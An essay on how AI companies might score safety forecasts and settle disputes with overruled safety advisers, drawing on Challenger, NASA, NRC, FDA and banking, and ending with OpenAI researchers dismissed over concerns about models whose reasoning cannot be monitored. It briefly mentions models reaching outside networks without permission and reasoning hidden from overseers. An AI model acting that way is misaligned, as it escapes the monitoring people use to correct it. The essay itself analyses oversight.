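Suppose Tarn's head of safety says that its model Tarn 6 has a 6 per cent chance of contributing to a major attack if the company releases it now, and a 1 per cent chance if the company waits for a better filter. The chief executive waits, and no attack follows. Nobody can score the 6 per cent forecast, because Tarn did not release the model then, so only the 1 per cent forecast belongs in the head of safety's record. It would be wrong to count the 6 per cent as a false alarm or to credit the head of safety with preventing an attack.

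The missing forecasts aren't a random sample, because leaders are more likely to heed grave warnings than mild ones. Suppose an adviser gives 20 planned releases a 10 per cent chance of disaster and another 20 a 1 per cent chance, and is exactly right about all 40. The company cancels the 20 more dangerous releases and goes ahead with the others. All 40 forecasts add up to 2.2 expected disasters, but the releases that go ahead will cause only 0.2 on average. Comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that the adviser had exaggerated the risk elevenfold.

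Leaving heeded warnings out of the score corrects this mistake but can protect a bad adviser. If a company always acts on its adviser's warnings, an adviser who puts the risk at 10 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent will never get a poor score.

By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up the chance to learn how the model would have behaved with customers. But its researchers had tested how well the model stayed within its limits, and someone could have predicted those results in writing beforehand.

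### What else a company can score

Tarn's head of safety gave separate figures for releasing now and for waiting, so it was clear which forecast to score. The chief executive could also see how much the delay would reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues call this difference "absolute risk mitigation". Here it is 5 percentage points, or $500 million in expected damage if an attack would cost $10 billion.

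Such forecasts need careful wording. If the chief executive will release now only if this week's tests go well, "the risk if we release now" already assumes good results, so it is lower than the risk of releasing regardless. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. That is what a decision-maker needs to know, but a company can never score the forecast because the situation it describes never quite occurs.

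Predictions of test results and incidents don't have this drawback. Before hired attackers try the new filter, the head of safety can predict how many will get past it. Tarn will have the answer in a few weeks whether or not it delays the release, and it could collect dozens of answers this way in a year. But he shouldn't run the tests that decide his own score.

Some predictions are more informative about the disaster than others. Karger and colleagues propose choosing among them with an "evidence ratio", which divides how far the answer would move people's average estimate of the disaster's probability by how much their estimates differ from one another. Suppose Tarn's advisers would put the chance of an attack at 8 per cent on average if an outsider beat the filter within a week, and at 2 per cent if nobody did. If their estimates typically vary by 2 points in each case, the ratio is 6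 ÷ 2, or 3. A question about who will win the World Series would have a ratio near zero, because the answer would barely change their estimates.

A company can also score near misses if everyone agrees in advance on what counts as one. Tarn might count any case where the model reaches an outside network without permission, or where a customer's own monitors stop an attack that the model helped to prepare. If both sides accept that about 1 near miss in 20 would turn into an attack, the head of safety's 5 per cent implies about one near miss per release, and the chief executive's 0.5 per cent implies about one in every ten releases. Five releases without a near miss would then favour the chief executive's figure by about 90 to 1, while five near misses over the same number of releases would favour the head of safety's by about 1,000 to 1.

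That is far quicker than waiting for attacks, but it depends on the 1 in 20 figure, which is invented here and no AI company could know with any confidence. If Tarn hasn't agreed on it, the chief executive can answer every near miss by saying the safeguards worked. The count also depends on how hard the company looks. A company that improves its monitoring, as OpenAI did in 2026, may find more near misses even as its models become safer.

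An independent reviewer can at least check the reasoning behind forecasts that events will never test. The reviewer can ask where a probability came from and whether it fits the forecaster's other figures. A forecaster who gives a 6 per cent chance of an attack within one year and 4 per cent within three years has made a mistake, whatever happens. Reviewers can also find that an adviser was right for bad reasons, which no score would show.

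Karger and colleagues would go further and score reviewers on how well they predict each other. In "reciprocal scoring", two separate teams of proven forecasters each predict the other's median estimate. The teams get their results within days, even for a question about 2050. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work in which such forecasts were often as accurate as forecasts of the events themselves, at least over short periods. They also admit that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. Tarn would therefore need reviewers who hadn't all learned about the danger from the same few papers.

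### How forecasters have done on AI

The largest test so far began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, including specialists on various dangers and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

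By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the specialists.

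The product of the specialists' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who always predicts no disaster has the same advantage.

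The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. At the end of 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, a level the median expert hadn't expected until the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast was still too low, but only by a few problems. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

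Making a question easier to score can also change its meaning, as happened with one of the panel's questions. It asked, in effect, what the panel itself would conclude about AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the answers reflect respondents' views of the panel's judgement as well as of AI, so they aren't a direct forecast of progress. The organisers corrected their wording but said that the main findings stood. Reciprocal scoring is open to a similar objection.

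*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, knowing that detail makes any story less likely to come true. The scenario mostly described one course of events and gave no probabilities for it, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

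In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* instead compared the pace of the AI 2027 scenario with reality, and found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's speed. In the scenario, the top score on a leading coding benchmark rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

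They published their method and their misses, which most forecasters don't do, but the result depended on choices they made afterwards. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. They averaged categories instead, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. One measure of coding ability was on pace when compared with the curve they had meant to publish, but a third too slow when compared with the one they had published by mistake. They also judged the descriptive predictions themselves, and rated most of them on pace. If an adviser's forecasts were scored this way, the rules for such cases would need to be set before the results came in, and preferably someone other than the adviser would do the judging.

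### From capabilities to catastrophe

An adviser could predict very well what a model will be able to do and still be badly wrong about the harm it will cause. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so a good short-term record can't settle an argument about catastrophe. Accuracy about capabilities may still matter for judging catastrophes, because nobody yet knows which long-term estimates are right, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

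Tarn's dispute shows how two people could agree on capabilities and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both say there is a 90 per cent chance that Tarn 6 can plan a major cyberattack, and a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail against a serious attempt. One thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a capable group will try, and the other thinks 5 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives 4.5 per cent for the first and 0.45 per cent for the second. This tenfold gap comes entirely from their estimates of whether a group will try, so accurate benchmark predictions, however many, would not narrow it.

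A similar gap exists among professional forecasters. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. On timelines, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly may still expect slow progress towards human-level AI, because they distrust benchmarks as a measure of it.

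A record on capabilities is still useful for one part of the argument. If the chief executive has repeatedly said that a model couldn't do something that it then did, her assurance that Tarn 6 can't plan an attack deserves less weight. The filter's failure rate and the number of serious attempts that Tarn detects can each have their own record. It is harder to check whether a model would behave as its developers intend. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong commented that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

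### An entry in a forecast log

Tarn could record its forecasts in a log kept by a member of staff who reports to the board, so that neither the head of safety nor the chief executive could change a figure later. The chief executive would write down her estimates before reading the head of safety's. The entry below is invented.

| Item | Entry of 10 February |
|---|---|
| Model | Tarn 6, with the current filter |
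| Recommendation | Wait until 1 May for the new filter |
| What counts as an attack | At least $10 billion of damage within a year of release, with material help from Tarn 6 |
| What counts as a near miss | The model reaches an outside network without permission, or a customer stops an attack that it helped to prepare |
| Main reason | Hired attackers beat the current filter using methods that a criminal group could copy |
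| What would change the adviser's mind | A binding contract that limits Tarn 6 to a dozen banks |
| Decision, 14 February | The chief executive accepts the delay, mainly because a large customer asked for the new filter |

The forecasts go underneath, and the keeper fills in the last column as the results arrive.

| Forecast | Head of safety | Chief executive | Result by 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
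| Attack, if Tarn releases on 1 March | 6% | 0.7% | Not scored, because Tarn waited |
| Attack, if Tarn releases on 1 May | 1% | 0.2% | Open until next May |
| Hired attackers beat the new filter in more than 5 of 150 attempts | 40% | 20% | No, they succeeded 3 times |
| An outsider publishes a way past the new filter within 30 days of release | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| A near miss within 90 days of release | 5% | 1% | No |

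On the three forecasts with results, the head of safety is ahead, with a Brier score of 0.08 to the chief executive's 0.18. Without the question about the outsider who got past the filter, the chief executive would be ahead. Tarn would need many more entries before either of them could claim to be the better forecaster. Tarn's lawyers may also dislike the log, since after an attack a court could read the 6 per cent and ask why anyone had considered releasing on 1 March.

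## How do other high-risk fields settle disputes between managers and experts?

NASA lets some engineers and safety officials block a decision until someone more senior settles the dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets any employee demand a formal review of a decision, but the review may finish after the decision has taken effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks outside experts to vote on new drugs but can ignore the result. Large banks have a chief risk officer who can take an objection to the board. Nobody has shown that any of these arrangements prevents disasters. The best evidence comes from banking, and even there cause and effect are uncertain.

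### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of its booster rockets had leaked because the rubber O-rings that sealed it failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, had advised against the launch the night before. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how managers reversed that advice in a few hours.

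Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and no shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). Thiokol raised the problem in a conference call late that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, took this as advice to delay and wanted to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

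In a second call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He also had tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

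The evidence was mixed. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on the 53°F flight, but also on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the parts, said the leak on the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer argued for it. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then said that management had to decide, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers changed the recommendation. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

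Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. That night its managers had instead tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Boisjoly testified that he felt this reversal during the meeting, but Lund said he missed it. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

Half an hour after Thiokol's reversal, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He told the Commission that the matter belonged at his level because the launch broke no existing rule. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had since agreed to launch. Lucas wasn't in the launch approval chain, and he didn't pass the information on.

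Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, but Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the NASA official above him, didn't know that the engineers had objected. They also didn't know that Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches the previous summer because of O-ring damage and had then waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's explanation, which stressed poor communication and management at Marshall, has dominated discussion of the accident. That explanation depends partly on what officials said afterwards, when each had a motive to believe that he would have stopped the launch.

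### Technical authority at NASA

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. NASA (2013) traces two of its later reforms, an independent technical authority and protection for dissenting opinions, to the board that investigated the accident.

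The managers of a NASA mission are responsible for its budget and schedule. Technical authorities are specialists outside the managers' chain of command who are responsible for whether the mission meets NASA's standards. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists three kinds, for engineering, safety and health. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, guidance from the shuttle era, managers must follow a technical authority's directions about its own requirements. A manager who disagrees can ask for a higher-level review but can't simply go ahead. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the dispute then goes to the next level of both chains of command, which meet only at the Administrator, who heads the agency.

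Anyone else at NASA can use the formal dissent process. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a training presentation, sets three conditions. The objection must have a sound rationale, and the dissenter must think it important enough for higher management to decide and ask for a recorded decision. Someone who would have chosen differently but "can live with it" shouldn't file a dissent. A dissent can go as high as the Administrator.

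NASA used these powers in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer and the head of safety both put in writing that the shuttle wasn't ready, because foam could still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, then the Administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue. The two officials didn't fight the decision, partly for that reason. The shuttle returned safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since people often read a lucky escape as a success. Griffin did know who disagreed with him and why, which Aldrich and Moore had not known in 1986.

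It is hard to say how well the system works in general. NASA claims in a training presentation that dissents have led to changes in many cases, but it doesn't seem to publish a count. Harrison (2018) compared dissent procedures for the NRC in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* and found that NASA measured its own only through questions in staff surveys.

### A dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

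The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. An NRC employee who disagrees with a document that managers are still reviewing can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of at least three people then investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The dissenter may nominate one member of the panel. Harrison notes that the dissenter can appeal the decision to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official.

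Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, followed one such case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. An emergency diesel generator at one of its reactors exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one working generator, but the repair would take much longer. The owner asked to run it for 21 days, and then for 62, and the NRC agreed both times.

Troy Pruett, a manager who oversaw the NRC's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants, filed differing opinions against both approvals. He argued that the approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. One of his nominees joined the panel, and management chose the other three members.

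The panel had several criticisms. Under NRC guidance, staff shouldn't review a request to run for more than 14 days with a generator out of service. The owner's risk estimate assumed that all the other safety equipment would be available throughout, and nobody at the NRC had independently checked the owner's estimates before the first approval. In 2015 the agency had refused another plant's request for 65 days, and the panel couldn't distinguish that request from Palo Verde's. A majority of the panel still concluded that the NRC had been right to approve Palo Verde's requests.

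Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, couldn't understand how the panel had found so many reasons why Pruett was right and then decided he was wrong. His frustration is understandable, but the two findings can be consistent, because staff can follow a poor procedure and still reach a safe decision, much as a chief executive can release a harmless AI model after skipping a test. The faults show that the NRC hadn't properly established that the reactor was safe to run, but it may still have been safe.

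The case also took too long to affect whether Palo Verde ran on one generator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* dates the approval to 4 January 2017, so even the longer period would have ended by early March. The panel reported on 5 June, when Pruett could change only how the NRC handled the next request.

### Do NRC dissenters prevail?

The NRC doesn't appear to publish how often dissenters win. NRC (2014) reported that employees had filed 28 differing opinions since 2004 and that the agency had decided 24 of them, but didn't give the number it had upheld. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent channels across the US government by the watchdog group POGO, found few public cases in which using one had led to change.

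A count of wins would also miss cases like Pruett's, in which the panel rejected his conclusion but proposed clearer rules. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, NRC dissenters exposed poor oversight at two other plants, and the problems might otherwise have stayed hidden. The senior staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving employees a formal hearing. This might discourage employees who expect a hearing to change something.

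The NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. But the survey left out anyone who had resigned, and badly treated employees are more likely to resign. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a separate internal survey of people who had used the non-concurrence process. Three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards.

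Neither survey can establish that managers retaliated. A later NRC study, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were pervasive. It added that employees may wrongly blame a poor review on their dissent, but that colleagues who hear the story may still keep quiet. In the 2014 agency-wide survey, 18 per cent of employees thought filing a differing opinion could hurt their careers, and another 46 per cent weren't sure.

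In March 2026 the NRC tried to shorten the delays in its reviews of differing opinions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency had aimed to decide these cases within 135 working days, about six months, but hadn't always done so. It now aims for 11 to 21 working days, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, and they don't reopen questions the agency has already answered.

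Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. The agency had tried the new procedure on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 working days on average. Two cases are too few to support his claim, and a differing opinion as complicated as Pruett's would be a much harder test. But a quick review could have finished while Palo Verde was still running on one generator.

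### The FDA and its advisory committees

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. For difficult cases, it can convene a committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and often vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote (MedCity News, *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, 2019).

The main study of how often the FDA goes against its advisory committees is Zhang and colleagues' *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which examined 376 meetings held between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 271 concerned a product's first approval and 78 a new use for an existing one, according to Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports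 that the FDA went against the committee 22 per cent of the time, and less often when the members were united.

The FDA was usually the more cautious side. STAT News' *The FDA disagrees with its own expert panels how often?* (2019) gives the split. In 75 per cent of the disagreements the agency was more restrictive than a committee that had voted in favour, and in 25 per cent it was less restrictive than one that had voted against. That works out at roughly 62 and 21 decisions in eight years, so the FDA was more permissive than its advisers in only about 6 per cent of the meetings. (Zhang and colleagues did find one exception to its caution, which is that it was less likely than its committees to order new safety changes.)

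Agreement seems to have increased since then. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that, by the consultancy 3D Communications' count, the FDA agreed with its committees 86 per cent of the time from 2017 to 2022. The agency approved a product after a negative vote only six times in that period.

These figures do little to support an AI executive who wants to release a model against her safety team's advice. When the FDA overrules its advisers, it usually does so to keep a product off the market, and it earns nothing from sales of the drugs it approves. In the earlier cases, every executive who overruled their advisers did so to go ahead with something.

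### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's best-known overruling of an advisory committee was its approval of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two nearly identical trials. One seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline and the other didn't. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voting members said no, and the other was uncertain.

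The FDA approved aducanumab the following June under a faster procedure for serious diseases. This allowed it to rely on a laboratory measure that was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, in this case the removal of protein deposits called amyloid from patients' brains. The FDA overruled its advisers on the trials and approved the drug without a committee vote on whether removing amyloid was likely to help.

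There was a case for approval, since patients had no treatment that slowed the disease and the procedure exists so that they don't have to wait years for certainty. The procedure also required Biogen to run another trial. But the agency could have put the new argument to the committee first, and a few more weeks would have mattered little after years of trials.

Three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later wrote the study *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making Through Expert Advisory Committees* with Joseph Daval. Its foreword says that such committees lend credibility to the FDA's judgements. The agency lost some of that credibility here. Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, in effect made a second decision on the same evidence when it refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave the drug up in 2024. Someone harmed by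 a cyberattack planned with the help of an AI model has no similar chance to refuse the model, because they are not its customer.

Outsiders could follow the dispute because the vote was public. The FDA must also publish its scientific reviews of a novel drug 30 days after approving it, along with any assessments by its leaders (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*). For aducanumab, these documents showed that the agency's own statisticians had also doubted the evidence.

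### Risk officers in banks

A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, and argues for limits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some banks gave this job to a senior executive and others to someone with little standing. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli asked whether the difference mattered.

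They scored large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was a top executive and was well paid compared with the chief executive, or if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, were less exposed to extreme losses, and performed better in their operations and on the stock market. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower exposure to extreme losses and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

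Strong risk officers may have restrained these banks. But a bank whose directors dislike risk might both hire a strong risk officer and make safer loans, in which case the officer could have had no effect. Suppose there are 100 cautious banks and 100 bold ones, and in a crisis 5 per cent of the cautious banks and 20 per cent of the bold ones fail, whoever their risk officers are. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, then 8 per cent of the banks with strong officers will fail, compared with 17 per cent of the others, even though the officers prevented no failures.

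Because the study measures risk management before the crisis, it doesn't credit banks for risk officers they hired only after losing money. Following the same banks for years also helps separate the officer's influence from a bank's lasting traits. But if a bank's directors become more cautious and promote the risk officer for that reason, the study can't fully separate the officer's influence from the directors' caution. The score also measures how senior the officer was, not the outcome of disagreements with the chief executive, so the study doesn't show how often strong risk officers won.

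American rules now require the chief risk officer at each of the largest banks to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A chief executive who rejects the officer's advice must therefore expect the directors to hear about it.

### The four systems compared

| Field | Who can stop the action | What an overruling costs the leader | Are reasons written? | Who hears an appeal |
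|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight (NASA) | A technical authority, on its own requirements, until someone higher up decides | The manager has to take the dispute to a superior, and the Administrator may have to decide it in person | Yes, in a formal dissent | Each higher level, up to the Administrator |
| Nuclear regulation (NRC) | Nobody, merely by filing a differing opinion | A panel examines the decision, and its criticisms may become public | Yes | The Executive Director for Operations |
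| Drugs (FDA) | The FDA, but not its advisory committee | A public contradiction of the experts, and perhaps resignations and lost trust | Yes, and the FDA publishes them for novel drugs it approves | Higher FDA management for staff, but nobody for the committee |
| Banking | The chief executive or board, or the risk officer where the bank's own rules allow it | The directors may ask why | Depends on the bank | The board's risk committee |

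In all four fields, someone can still overrule the experts, so most of the protection comes from informing another person who has the power to intervene. The NRC's procedure does this slowly, and the FDA's does it in public. Before the Challenger launch, Mulloy and Reinartz could each keep the dispute from reaching such a person by saying nothing.

### What AI companies lack

The FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold, but no regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. A drug company's chief executive may reject her own scientists' doubts, but she then has to persuade officials who gain nothing from the sale. The final judge of the evidence on an AI model is usually an executive or director at the company selling it. If an AI company copied the FDA's advisory committees without the agency's independence, it would have a body like OpenAI's well-being council, which can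 object unanimously but has no one else to persuade if the company's leaders overrule it.

AI companies also have few agreed tests. Pruett could point to a rule that specified 14 days and an approval that specified 62, and even the panel that ruled against him agreed that the two differed. A safety adviser who thinks a model's safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no comparable number to cite. An appeal panel would have to judge the danger for itself, which takes more time and expertise than checking whether someone followed a rule.

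Banks' third advantage is their long record of losses. They have made millions of loans through several recessions, so a risk officer can show what happened the last time lending standards fell. AI companies have no such record for catastrophic misuse. NASA had little data either, because the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the Challenger disaster and just one of those flights had been nearly as cold. Boisjoly could not put a number on his fear, a problem that someone who tests AI models for biological dangers would recognize. NASA's procedures are therefore probably the most useful for AI companies to copy, because NASA designed them for disputes in which neither side could prove its case.

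### What they could copy now

At the invented company Tarn, the safety advisory group recommended delaying Tarn 5 by six weeks, but the chief executive released the model anyway. To handle such disputes better, Tarn could start by having its testers report to an executive whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. That executive could take an objection to the board without the chief executive's permission. Tarn could do this without a regulator, as long as its directors were willing to listen.

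Tarn could also hold the release while an appeal is under way. The NRC's new target of 11 to 21 working days suggests that a review needn't take long, and three or four weeks is less than the delay the group asked for. The group, the chief executive and the board might each choose one of the panel's three members, so that management wouldn't have the majority it had at Palo Verde. Tarn could borrow NASA's conditions for a formal dissent and reject objections that don't meet them, so that one stubborn adviser couldn't hold up every release.

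The chief executive could answer the group's objections in writing. According to Harrison's comparison, an FDA official who decides against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. A memo would be most useful when data are poor, because the chief executive would have to say which uncertain assumption she was relying on. Tarn could publish the memo later with the security details removed, as the FDA does with its reviews.

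Before any tests begin, Tarn should also record who has to prove what. If the rule bars release until the safety team has positive evidence that a model's safeguards work, an inconclusive test delays the release. The chief executive could still change the rule, but she would have to do so openly. Lund's side accepted the opposite rule during a phone call, and he realised this only days later.

Asking a room whether anyone objects isn't enough. Boisjoly was in the building when Reinartz asked everyone on the call for objections, but he stayed silent because he had already argued and lost. He also testified that nobody had polled him about the final recommendation. Tarn could ask each specialist for a written yes or no before the launch and send the unedited answers to whoever makes the decision. For Challenger, that would have meant sending about ten short notes to Aldrich and Moore.

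## What can advisers do after they have been overruled?

Advisers who are overruled can put their objection in writing, appeal to the board, talk to an outside assessor, report to a regulator, speak publicly or resign. None of these lets them stop a release, so they still have to persuade someone who can. California law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to a manager or the government, but that protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside researcher. Companies have occasionally changed course after an adviser escalated a dispute, usually when they were under pressure from others too.

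### Putting the objection in writing

An overruled adviser can write a memo without anyone's permission, and the most useful memos include a prediction. On the day Tarn's chief executive releases Tarn 5 against her safety advisory group's advice, a member of the group could write to her: "I expect an outsider to publish a way past the filter by 1 August. If that happens, we should restrict the model to vetted customers." She may reject this advice too, but by August they will both know whether the prediction came true. The memo also gives her a way to change course without admitting that the whole release was a mistake.

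There isn't much evidence that memos work. The emails that two OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face break-in didn't slow the tests. They had more effect afterwards, when they helped reporters show that the company had been warned.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its inquiry. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. This is better than emailing an executive, who can dismiss the concern with a reply. But a company can release a new model in less than a quarter. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after its developer shelved GPT-6.1. And unlike a formal dissent at NASA, a report under the Californian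 law doesn't require someone more senior to decide the dispute.

### Appealing to the board

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but an employee has to get its attention first. The *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee raise a suspected violation or a concern about how the company is applying the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate, but it doesn't promise that the committee will hear the employee. The framework also allows the chief executive to reject the advisory group's recommendation, so an employee who objects can't call that a violation and would have to argue that she had judged the danger badly.

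Going to the board can also be risky. thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, recalls the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that those concerns led to his dismissal.

Even an adviser who persuades the directors may not succeed. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Sam Altman of dishonesty. The board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Sutskever left the company the next year. His complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a particular model, but a board that delayed an important release could meet similar resistance from employees and investors.

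### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns with managers and worked closely with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

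Balesni and Korbak worried about losing a way to supervise AI models. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and people or software can check it for signs of trouble. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that might make models more capable but leave less of their reasoning readable. Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. He told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times reprinted, that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

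On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with Greenblatt automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

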